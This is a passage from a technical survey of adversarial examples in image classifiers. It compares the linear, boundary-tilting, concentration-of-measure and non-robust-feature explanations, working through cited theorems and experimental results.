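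The √d factor compares two distances without fixing either of them, so it leaves open why the boundary is so close in the first place. Fawzi and colleagues approached that question through what they call distinguishability, a measure of how far apart the classes are for a given family of classifiers. For linear classifiers, it is the distance between the average input of one class and the average input of the other. If the classes are equally common and the score has no constant term, then

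average boundary distance ≤ ½ × distance between the class averages + 2M × error rate

where M is the greatest length an input can have. A linear classifier that makes no errors therefore cannot keep its inputs farther from the boundary, on average, than half the distance between the class averages.

The averages of different classes are often close together, because photographs of one kind of object vary so much. Half the distance between the averages was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, while the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 and 0.39. An accurate linear classifier therefore has to put its boundary much closer to most images than the nearest image of the other class is.

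For quadratic classifiers, distinguishability depends on how pairs of pixels vary together, and the limit is usually higher. On the digits, more flexible classifiers had larger boundary distances: 0.19 for the quadratic one, 0.24 for the cubic one and 0.32 for the most robust one tested, which also made the fewest errors. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. But on the photographs no classifier exceeded 0.06, so more flexibility alone did not solve the problem there.

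In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries and to attackers with a limited choice of directions. In their semi-random regime, the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The shortest perturbation that flips the label is then about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. This is random noise when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m = d. An attacker limited to 200 random directions out of 20,000 needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. On an image, a perturbation of that length might still be invisible.

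For a curved boundary, the result holds only if the curvature is small enough. The 2016 paper defines curvature using the largest ball that touches each point of the boundary, from either side, without crossing it. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls. In the example with 200 directions, that radius has to be several hundred times the boundary distance. If the boundary bends more sharply, it may wrap around the input, so that random noise reaches it sooner, or curve away, so that some directions never reach it. Experiments on deep networks matched the formula closely, which Fawzi and colleagues took as evidence that the boundaries of these networks curve little.

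### Thousands of random draws

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how well random noise reveals that an image is easy to attack. They split three small-image datasets into pairs of classes, trained a separate network for each pair, and attacked every image with a gradient method. For each image that the attack flipped, they recorded the L2 length of the smallest successful perturbation, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from each of four balls, with radii 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length. They counted an image as flipped by noise at a given radius if any of the 2,000 draws changed its label. They ran a similar test on two ready-made ImageNet networks. The table gives their results for test images, and the noise columns cover only images that the attack had flipped.

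| Dataset | Flipped by the attack | Noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that for a flat boundary, the chance that one random draw flips the label is at most ½ · (1 − 1/k²)^(d/2), where k is the radius of the ball divided by the distance to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 with k = 10, this is about one in ten million. At that rate, 2,000 draws would flip fewer than one image in 5,000, but in the experiment they flipped 40.6% of images. Random noise is a poor test, as the formula implies, but it flips labels more often than the formula predicts.

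The mismatch probably arises because the boundaries bend towards the images in some directions, or because the attack missed the shortest perturbation. If the true distance to the boundary were half the length of the perturbation that the attack found, roughly one draw in 350 would cross a flat boundary, and almost every image's label would flip at least once in 2,000 draws.

Their theory shows that a gap between the data and the boundary can hide the weakness. They imagined two classes that each fill half of a high-dimensional ball, with the flat faces towards each other and the boundary midway between them. If the gap between the faces is fixed, the chance that random noise of a given length changes a label shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. If there is no gap, the chance never falls below a certain level, because in high dimensions nearly all points in each half lie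 very close to its flat face. Someone who tests a classifier only with random noise may therefore mistake a small gap for real robustness. Training with random noise did not help much.

### The same comparison on brain scans

Medical scans can have many more inputs than photographs. Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, trained a network that distinguishes glioma from meningioma, two kinds of brain tumour, with 96% accuracy on test patients. Its input is four MRI volumes of 128 × 128 × 128 points, nearly 8.4 million numbers in total, with each volume rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They then compared the fast gradient sign method with noise of the same size in a random direction.

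| ε (in standard deviations) | Labels flipped by the attack | Gliomas flipped | Meningiomas flipped | Flipped by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 33.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0% |

The square root of 8.4 million is about 2,900, so if the network were linear with equal weights, random noise would need a size of 29 standard deviations per point to shift the score as far as the attack does at 0.01. The linear explanation therefore predicts no flips from the noise. The reported counts match the 420 patients whom the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. Zero flips among 420 patients is still compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 0.7%. Classifications the network was less confident in might also have been easier to flip.

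Error rates on unaltered scans are a poor guide to which class is easier to attack. The network mislabelled 6.4% of gliomas and only 1.5% of meningiomas on these scans, but attacks flipped the labels of meningiomas far more often.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a large shift in the score means little until it is compared with the score itself. The largest shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, but so does the score, w·x, if the new inputs resemble the old ones, so the ratio between them stays the same. An experiment with enlarged images of digits supported this.

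The 20,000-gene classifier shows when the objection applies. Suppose that two cell types differ by 1 unit in every gene, each in the direction of its weight. Their average scores then differ by 200. If the boundary is midway between them, a typical cell's score is 100 from the boundary, and the chosen perturbation moves the score by only 10, far too little to flip the label. Now suppose that only 1,000 genes differ, while the classifier still puts a weight of 0.01 on all 20,000. The average scores differ by 10, a typical cell's score is 5 from the boundary, and the same perturbation easily flips the label. The classifier is fragile in this case because it puts weight on the other 19,000 genes, which carry no information about the cell type.

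Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and to weight all 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary means turning the right half mid-grey, and a person couldn't tell the class of that image either. Changes with chosen signs are still about 71 (√5,000) times as effective as changes with random signs. The √d factor therefore holds for this classifier even though no small perturbation can fool it.

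Tanay and Griffin's third objection concerned the evidence from MNIST. They showed that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, which are plainly visible, look like the average 3 minus the average 7. They doubted that such perturbations could explain the invisible, noise-like perturbation that made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

### A boundary that tilts towards the data

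Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real data hardly vary in some directions. A classifier can therefore put a large weight on such a direction without changing many of the labels it gives the training examples. But that weight tilts the boundary until it lies almost alongside the data, so a small step in that direction crosses the boundary.

Two inputs are enough to see this. Let x1 average −1 in class A and +1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Let x2 average 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. On a graph with x1 running across and x2 running up, the data form two short, flat streaks on the horizontal axis. The upright line x1 = 0 separates them well. Adding a multiple of x2 to the score tilts the line towards the horizontal:

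| Boundary | Distance from the centre of class B | Shortest change that reaches it | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0.3 in a million |
| x1 + 10·x2 = 0 | 0.1 | (−0.01, −0.099) | 0.3 in a million |
| x1 + 100·x2 = 0 | 0.01 | (−0.0001, −0.01) | 4 in a million |
| x1 + 1,000·x2 = 0 | 0.001 | (−0.000001, −0.001) | 16% |

The third line is a hundred times closer to the data than the first, but the difference in accuracy is too small to detect with an ordinary test set. An attacker can reach the third line from the centre of class B by changing x2 by 0.01 and x1 hardly at all. That change is tiny compared with the distance between the classes but ten times the standard deviation of x2, so the altered input lies well outside the data. The fourth line is tilted too far, and accuracy falls sharply because the normal variation in x2 is enough to carry ordinary inputs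 across it.

With only two inputs, random noise also crosses the tilted boundary easily. A random step of length 0.02 from the centre of class B crosses the third line one time in three. If the data had 20,000 inputs and the classifier ignored all but these two, a random step of that length would typically cover only about a seventieth of the distance to the boundary. The boundary is therefore close because it is tilted, and random noise fails to reach it because of the √d factor.

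Tanay and Griffin give a formula for how many labels change when a boundary tilts. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. They measure a real classifier's tilt as the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average is closest to the input. The angle is zero when there is no tilt and approaches 90 degrees when the tilt is extreme.

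An experiment on what causes tilt replaced 5% of the black and white half-images with pure noise. A support vector machine with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3 degrees and still had no easy adversarial examples. Without the penalty, it fitted every noise image perfectly, tilted by 87 degrees, and could be fooled by barely visible, noise-like perturbations similar to the one that fooled GoogLeNet. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs can explain the difference.

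On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, weakening the penalty in seven steps increased the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees. Errors on new digits were lowest at tilts between these extremes. Some tilt therefore helps accuracy, and only the tilt beyond that comes from overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples).

A penalty on large weights may not prevent tilt if preprocessing has rescaled the inputs. When Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, a pixel that hardly varied counted as much as one that varied a lot. The classifier had a test error of only 1.2% but tilted by about 86 degrees, more than any classifier trained on the original pixels. Standardising each gene in an expression profile could have the same effect, because a moderate weight on a gene's rescaled value can correspond to a very large weight on its original value.

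### What each account predicts

If the linear explanation is right, the score should change at a steady rate along the direction of the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on ReLU networks, which divide the input space into many regions and are exactly linear within each one. An image and its altered copy lay in different regions, and the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed more regions than a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

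It does rule out the strict version, in which the image and its altered copy share one linear region. But the number of regions is weak evidence of how much the slopes change from one to the next. A gentle curve made of many short straight pieces crosses many regions and is still nearly straight. The attack works if enough of the slopes keep their signs along the way, and the error rates of the one-step method suggest that they often do. Boundary tilting is compatible with either case, since a tilted boundary can be flat or curved.

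The tilting account, unlike the linear one, predicts that successful perturbations lie mostly along directions in which the data hardly vary. This was true for the overfitted linear classifiers of 3s and 7s. The tilting account also predicts that the right penalty on weights makes a classifier harder to fool without reducing the number of inputs or making the classifier less linear. This was true for linear classifiers on raw pixels. For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin offered it only as a hypothesis and said they did not know how to apply such a penalty effectively. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as averaging several models, did not make networks much less vulnerable.

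Overfitting alone also cannot easily explain why perturbations transferred between networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on separate halves of the data. If each boundary had tilted only to fit chance patterns in its own training images, the tilts should have had little in common. The linear explanation accounts for the transfer more easily, because classifiers that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights. Tilting can explain it too, but only if the networks share tilts that improve accuracy on new images, which would mean that some low-variance patterns help to predict the label.

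## Whether high-dimensional data makes fragility unavoidable

The linear and tilting explanations attribute the weakness to the classifier, so different weights could in principle remove it. From about 2018, several groups argued that no choice of weights could remove it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, for any classifier with enough input features, almost every example has a small perturbation that flips its label. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about whether real data satisfy those assumptions.

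### Concentration of measure

Consider the cube of all inputs whose n values lie between 0 and 1, and pick any part of it that holds half the volume. If n is large, nearly every point in the cube is close to that part, whatever its shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The share of the cube that lies farther than an L2 distance of ε from the chosen half is at most

exp(−πε²)

which is 4.3% for ε = 1 and less than one part in 200,000 for ε = 2. The number of dimensions does not appear in this limit, although distances in the cube grow with it. Two random points are typically about √(n/6) apart, or 23 for a CIFAR-10 image and 158 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A step of length 1, spread evenly over that photograph, changes each value by less than one grey level.

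One such half contains the images whose values add up to less than n/2. The total for a random image typically differs from n/2 by only about 0.29√n, because the high and low values mostly cancel. Lowering every value by the same amount reduces the total by √n per unit of L2 length, so a typical random image is about 0.29 from the boundary however large n is. The same cancellation explains why a perturbation with chosen signs has a √d advantage over one with random signs.

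### From a few errors to errors nearby

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace the first use of this geometry to *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which Gilmer and colleagues put two classes on two spheres with the same centre. Suppose the inner sphere has radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and a classifier mislabels 1% of its surface. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form one round cap. Even then, a typical point on the sphere is only about 0.10 from the cap, while two random points are 1.41 apart. In 20,000 dimensions, the distance to the cap falls to 0.016.

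Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the result holds even for an optimal classifier, but this calculation works only if the classifier makes errors. A classifier that compares each input's length with a threshold midway between the two radii makes none, and changing its label takes a step of at least half the gap between the spheres.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2019), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised the argument to every data distribution that concentrates strongly enough, including random points in the cube. They used the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the cube, the points within about 1.21 of an error must fill at least half of it. Otherwise the remaining points would fill more than half, and by the limit above less than 1% of the cube could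 be that far from them, yet the errors fill 1% and would all be that far away. Extending the distance by 1 then covers at least 95.7% of the cube, so at least that share of inputs is within about 2.2 of an input that the classifier gets wrong. Better accuracy hardly helps, because with one error in a million the distance rises only to 3.1.

### Perfect classifiers

An attacker who only has to change the label can succeed even if the classifier makes no errors. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) considered all possible images of a given size and any class that contains at most half of them. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, their theorem implies that at least 97.7% of the images in such a class get another label after a suitable change to 584 or fewer of their 150,528 values. The theorem cannot be made much stronger, because a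 classifier that adds up all the values and compares the total with half the maximum comes within a constant factor of the theorem's limit on robustness.

Dai and Gifford point out that the same limit applies to people. If a person labels images but leaves everything that looks like static unlabelled, the labelled images make up less than half of all possible images, so small changes can remove the label from most of them. Line drawings are one example, since a thin outline of a parachute drawn over static changes few pixels but gives the image a meaning.

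However, the theorem counts every possible image equally, and photographs are a negligible fraction of them. Most images that a person would label "parachute" are probably static with a faint parachute in it. The theorem could therefore be true even if every photograph were far from any boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues took account of how often images occur in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019). Their theorem gives each class a probability density, which is 1 everywhere if the class is spread evenly over the cube and higher where its images crowd together. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches. If the classifier gives the class less than half of the cube, then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or within ε of a different label, with probability at least

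1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected a typo in the original statement to get this form.) The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier labels as other classes. That part holds more than half the volume, so very little of the cube is farther than ε from it. So small a volume can hold little of the class's probability unless the class's density there is very high.

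For ε = 1 and U = 1, the formula gives 99.3%, so nearly every image is fragile. If U is above about 145, the result is below zero and carries no information. A density of 145 is easy to reach in 3,072 dimensions. The table shows what happens if each value in a class of CIFAR-10-sized images is spread evenly over a shortened range.

| Range of each value | Peak density U | Smallest ε at which the bound exceeds zero |
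|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 0.998 | 470 | 1.15 |
| 0 to 0.99 | 3 × 10^13 | 3.0 |
| 0 to 0.9 | about 10^141 | 10.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | about 10^925 | 26.0 |

In the bottom row, the bound gives no information about perturbations shorter than 26, which is longer than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

### Classes that occupy a tiny volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal based their reply to the theorem, *Adversarial examples might be avoidable* (2023), on this gap. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this "localised" instead, to distinguish it from concentration of measure. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, with the volume shrinking at a rate that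 depends on the size of perturbation the classifier must withstand.

Because two tiny regions can touch, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist only if the classes are both localised and far enough apart. Suppose that every image of one class is within a distance of 1 of a template, every image of another class is within 1 of a second template, and the templates are 10 apart. A flat boundary midway between the templates is then at least 4 away from every image, in any number of dimensions.

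Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, had already proved a limit that still holds when the data is localised, because it does not depend on volume in the space of images. They assumed that a generator produces each image from d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. With d = 100, the possible images form at most a 100-dimensional sheet in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, so they occupy no volume.

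Their argument depends on the generator being smooth, so that a small change in the random numbers makes only a small change in the image. If someone gradually changes the numbers that produce a cat into those that produce a truck, the label must flip at some point, and the image barely changes there. The classes therefore touch unless the generator's output can change abruptly.

Concentration of measure then applies to the random numbers. Suppose that a change of length t in the numbers moves the image by at most L·t, and that no class contains more than half of the data. The share of images that are within η of a different label is at least

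1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average length is about √d and L is 1, a perturbation of size η is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The same argument shows that two accurate classifiers must share many of these perturbations even if their weights are unrelated, which is another possible explanation of transfer.

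Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with the behaviour of real networks. For each dataset, they used a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. The table gives the perturbation length, as a share of image length, that is enough to fool the classifier on a quarter of the images.

| Dataset | Most that any classifier could achieve | Undefended networks | Adversarially trained network |
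|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.020% to 0.023% | 0.20% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 networks are more than 400 times as fragile as the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues think the true limit on robustness for images is lower than the one they proved, so a sharper proof might close part of the gap. As it stands, the theorem cannot account for most of the observed fragility. The researchers also infer from it that if small perturbations do not fool human vision, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs.

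### The same pictures at four resolutions

According to the theorems, more dimensions make attacks easier, but comparing MNIST with ImageNet is a poor test because their pictures differ in content as well as size. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 computer-generated images to be classified by which of ten generators made them. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, covering four architectures with and without defences.

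To measure localisation, they enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. This required more images than dimensions, so they used resolutions of only 32 to 96 pixels and made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. At 32 by 32 pixels, the sides of a box around a class of seed images had a geometric mean of about 0.45, which gives a volume of roughly 10 to the power −1,067. At 96 by 96 pixels, the mean was 0.05. The food and computer-generated images showed the same trend.

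The boxes probably exaggerate the trend. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and about 30,000 copies made from a few hundred photographs are barely enough to cover that many dimensions, so some sides come out too short. But even the boxes at 32 by 32 pixels are small enough to make Shafahi's bound useless. It would be informative only for perturbations that change a typical value by at least about half its range.

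The attacks nevertheless became easier. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the smallest mean squared change per value that flipped 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives this change for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, and converts it to grey levels and total L2 length.

| Task | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Typical change in grey levels | L2 length |
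|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 → 0.000043 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 → 0.000057 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 → 0.0000031 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 23 for image generators, while the L2 length of the perturbation rose in all three tasks. Whether attacks became easier depends on which measure is used. Mean squared change is fairer for pictures that differ only in resolution. If a photograph and its perturbation are both enlarged by copying each pixel, they look the same as before, but the L2 length of the perturbation increases. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side would multiply it by 6.25. The measured lengths rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7, so the extra pixels helped the attacker, but less than in the theorems, where a fixed L2 length is enough at every resolution.

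One of the architectures resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it to a frozen, pretrained image encoder, so the main part of the classifier was the same for every picture size. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed to fool it still fell about tenfold for seeds and more than sixfold for food as the original pictures got larger. An attacker who edits a 64-pixel picture can make only coarse patterns, which the resizing also smooths, while a larger picture allows finer ones. The extra dimensions probably helped the attacker here by giving more directions to choose from.

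Forcing a particular wrong label took surprisingly little extra change to the input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that under Shafahi's assumptions, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen class has an upper limit that depends on the share of the cube the class occupies, not on the number of dimensions. For a class that occupies a tenth of the cube, an extra distance of about 0.86 is enough. In the experiments, targeted attacks at 64 pixels needed about 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones. At 400 pixels the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food but rose to 3.9 for image generators, where the perturbations were so small that the ratio was hard to measure reliably.

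### Convolutional networks with random weights

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not tell whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) isolated the role of network design in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, with a theorem that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel studied these networks before training, when the weights are independent random draws from a bell curve.

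They considered networks with random weights that choose between two labels by the sign of a single output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 95% over the weights. The length of the step depends on the architecture but not on the number of values in the image. The length of the image vector grows with the square root of that number, so the step becomes a smaller fraction of it as images get larger. For a random linear classifier, no perturbation of a smaller order of length would flip the sign.

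The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient at the input is at least C long.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Moving against the gradient for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output becomes negative. The full proof uses a single step instead of this gradual descent. Fragility in these networks arises much as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, because the output is close to linear over the distance needed to change its sign.

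The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, whose number of channels (the values stored at each position) grows little from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which allows smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. The larger restriction is that the weights are random. An untrained network cannot recognise anything, and training could move the boundary closer to real images or farther away. The theorem shows that neither training nor any property of natural images is necessary for fragility, but trained networks may be fragile for additional reasons.

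### How much of the input space a network gives to each class

Training clearly matters, because networks with the same number of inputs differ widely in robustness. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 networks that all take 3,072 inputs. Their robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly under the strongest attack tried, ranged from 0% to over 70%. To explain the differences, Salvatore and colleagues looked at the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold for that class. The manifold for "cat" contains every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would see a cat in it.

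They sampled these sets with a variant of PGD that doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. It starts from random values between 0 and 1 and takes gradient steps that raise the class probability until it exceeds 0.9.

To describe how widely the samples spread, they used the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ1, λ2, … of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the samples do not vary together along any two of them:

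participation ratio = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others, the ratio is k. If it is 9 in one direction, 1 in another and zero in the rest, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results even when the text was a string of random letters, although its samples had to match the text about twice as closely as ordinary photographs match a simple caption. Almost all of the samples look like static.

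Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which extends in so many directions must pass close to every image. They made this precise for a toy model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, and the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by an average squared distance of 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

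For D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510, almost as large as between two random points. In the simulation, with radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives only 11 in that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by the usual budget of 8/255. The toy model explains why a set with more dimensions is closer, but the distance it gives is still too large for such a perturbation to cover.

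If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower participation ratios and sets that are farther from random images. Both were true across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the average squared distance from random static rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but also rose with robustness. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had ratios of only 80 to 140, and some of the samples were recognisable as those animals.

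### What the participation ratio measures

A network's probabilities change continuously, so an input with a "cat" probability above 0.9 is surrounded by others that also exceed 0.9. Every such set of inputs therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, whether the network is robust or fragile. The participation ratio instead depends only on how evenly the samples spread over different directions, so even a thin, curved set can have a very high ratio. A circle is a one-dimensional curve with a ratio of 2, and a wire that winds equally through all 3,072 directions would have a ratio of 3,072.

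A set can also have a high ratio without filling most of the cube's volume. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so at most one of the ten sets can fill more than half the volume.

Salvatore and colleagues also used a second measure, which would not overestimate the dimension of a winding wire if there were enough samples. It compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. They obtained at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary network and about 150 for the most robust networks, compared with about 20 for natural images. Both network values are lower bounds, because a million samples are far too few to cover sets with so many dimensions.

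The sampling method also casts doubt on the figure of 3,060. The sampling starts from pure static, and a million images of static would give about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a short climb, the samples keep nearly all of the static's spread. The high ratio then mainly shows that almost any random image is a short distance from one that the network confidently labels "cat", which is very close to the fragility the ratio is supposed to explain. The two predictions are also not independent tests, because a longer climb can change the static more.

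A correlation across 18 networks also doesn't show that a smaller set makes a network robust. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy separately. The two also don't always change together. One network reached 43% robust accuracy, far more than an ordinary network, while its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the ratio for frogs was barely lower than an ordinary network's. A more direct test would be to train networks to have smaller sets, without using adversarial examples, and then attack them.

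### Confident false positives among digital organisms

A classifier with short inputs can also assign far too much of the input space to a class. In *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026), Ankit Gupta and Christoph Adami trained a neural network to recognise computer programs that can copy themselves. The programs run in Avida, a platform for studying digital evolution, and each position holds one of 26 instructions (*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators*, 2015). Gupta and Adami used programs of nine instructions. Of the about 5.4 trillion possible programs of this length, only about 36,000 can replicate.

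On a test set, the network recognised all 3,618 replicators and misclassified 2 of 3,618 other programs as replicators. Gupta and Adami then changed programs one mutation at a time, using the network's predicted probability to decide which mutations to keep. According to Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life*, the search found a false replicator from every starting program, in as few as 150 changes.

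The 150 changes are not a small perturbation, because a program has only nine positions and the final program may have nothing in common with the first. The experiment does show that a network with a nearly perfect test score can make a very large number of confident errors. If the test set's error rate of 2 in 3,618 held for all non-replicators, the network would accept about 3 billion of them, or some 80,000 for every true replicator. Two errors are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave far more false replicators than true ones. Since a program has only nine positions and an image has thousands of values, the main cause here is the rarity of replicators among the possible programs, not high dimensionality.

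Gupta and Adami's network could classify a program only as a replicator or a non-replicator. In *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests giving such classifiers an "unknown" category for inputs unlike any in their training data. Adami next plans to repeat the test with real-world data.

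## Which features networks learn, and how they store them

Geometric limits apply to every classifier, so they cannot explain why a trained network is sensitive to some directions and not others, or why separately trained networks tend to be sensitive to the same ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these directions correspond to real patterns in the data. Photographs contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, even on new photographs. A network trained only for accuracy therefore uses them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

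### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into one number. They use two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Two averages then describe it:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [ the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

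The second average is taken after an attacker applies the most damaging perturbation within the budget to each input. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls this average "robust usefulness". A feature is useful if the first average is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on normal data but loses or reverses that connection under attack.

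Suppose an input has two numbers, and positive and negative labels are equally common. The first number, x1, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The second, x2, is +0.01 or −0.01 and has the same sign as the label 99% of the time. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.05.

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy if used alone | Accuracy under attack |
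|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 · x2 | 0.98 | −4.02 | 99% | 0% |

Multiplying x2 by 100 gives it a variance of 1, but also turns a change of 0.05 into a change of 5, far more than the feature's normal range. Training for accuracy alone favours x2 because the loss does not penalise features that are easy to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a clue than any other equally predictive pattern.

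### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

The first of their two main experiments kept ordinary training but changed the training images. Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features, and treated the activity of its last hidden layer as the list of features it uses. They then made a substitute for each CIFAR-10 training image:

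1. Pick another training image at random, without regard to its label.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same last-layer activity as the original image.
3. Give the result the original image's label.

The features the robust network uses should predict the label as well as before. Every other feature comes from the randomly picked image, so it should not predict the label.

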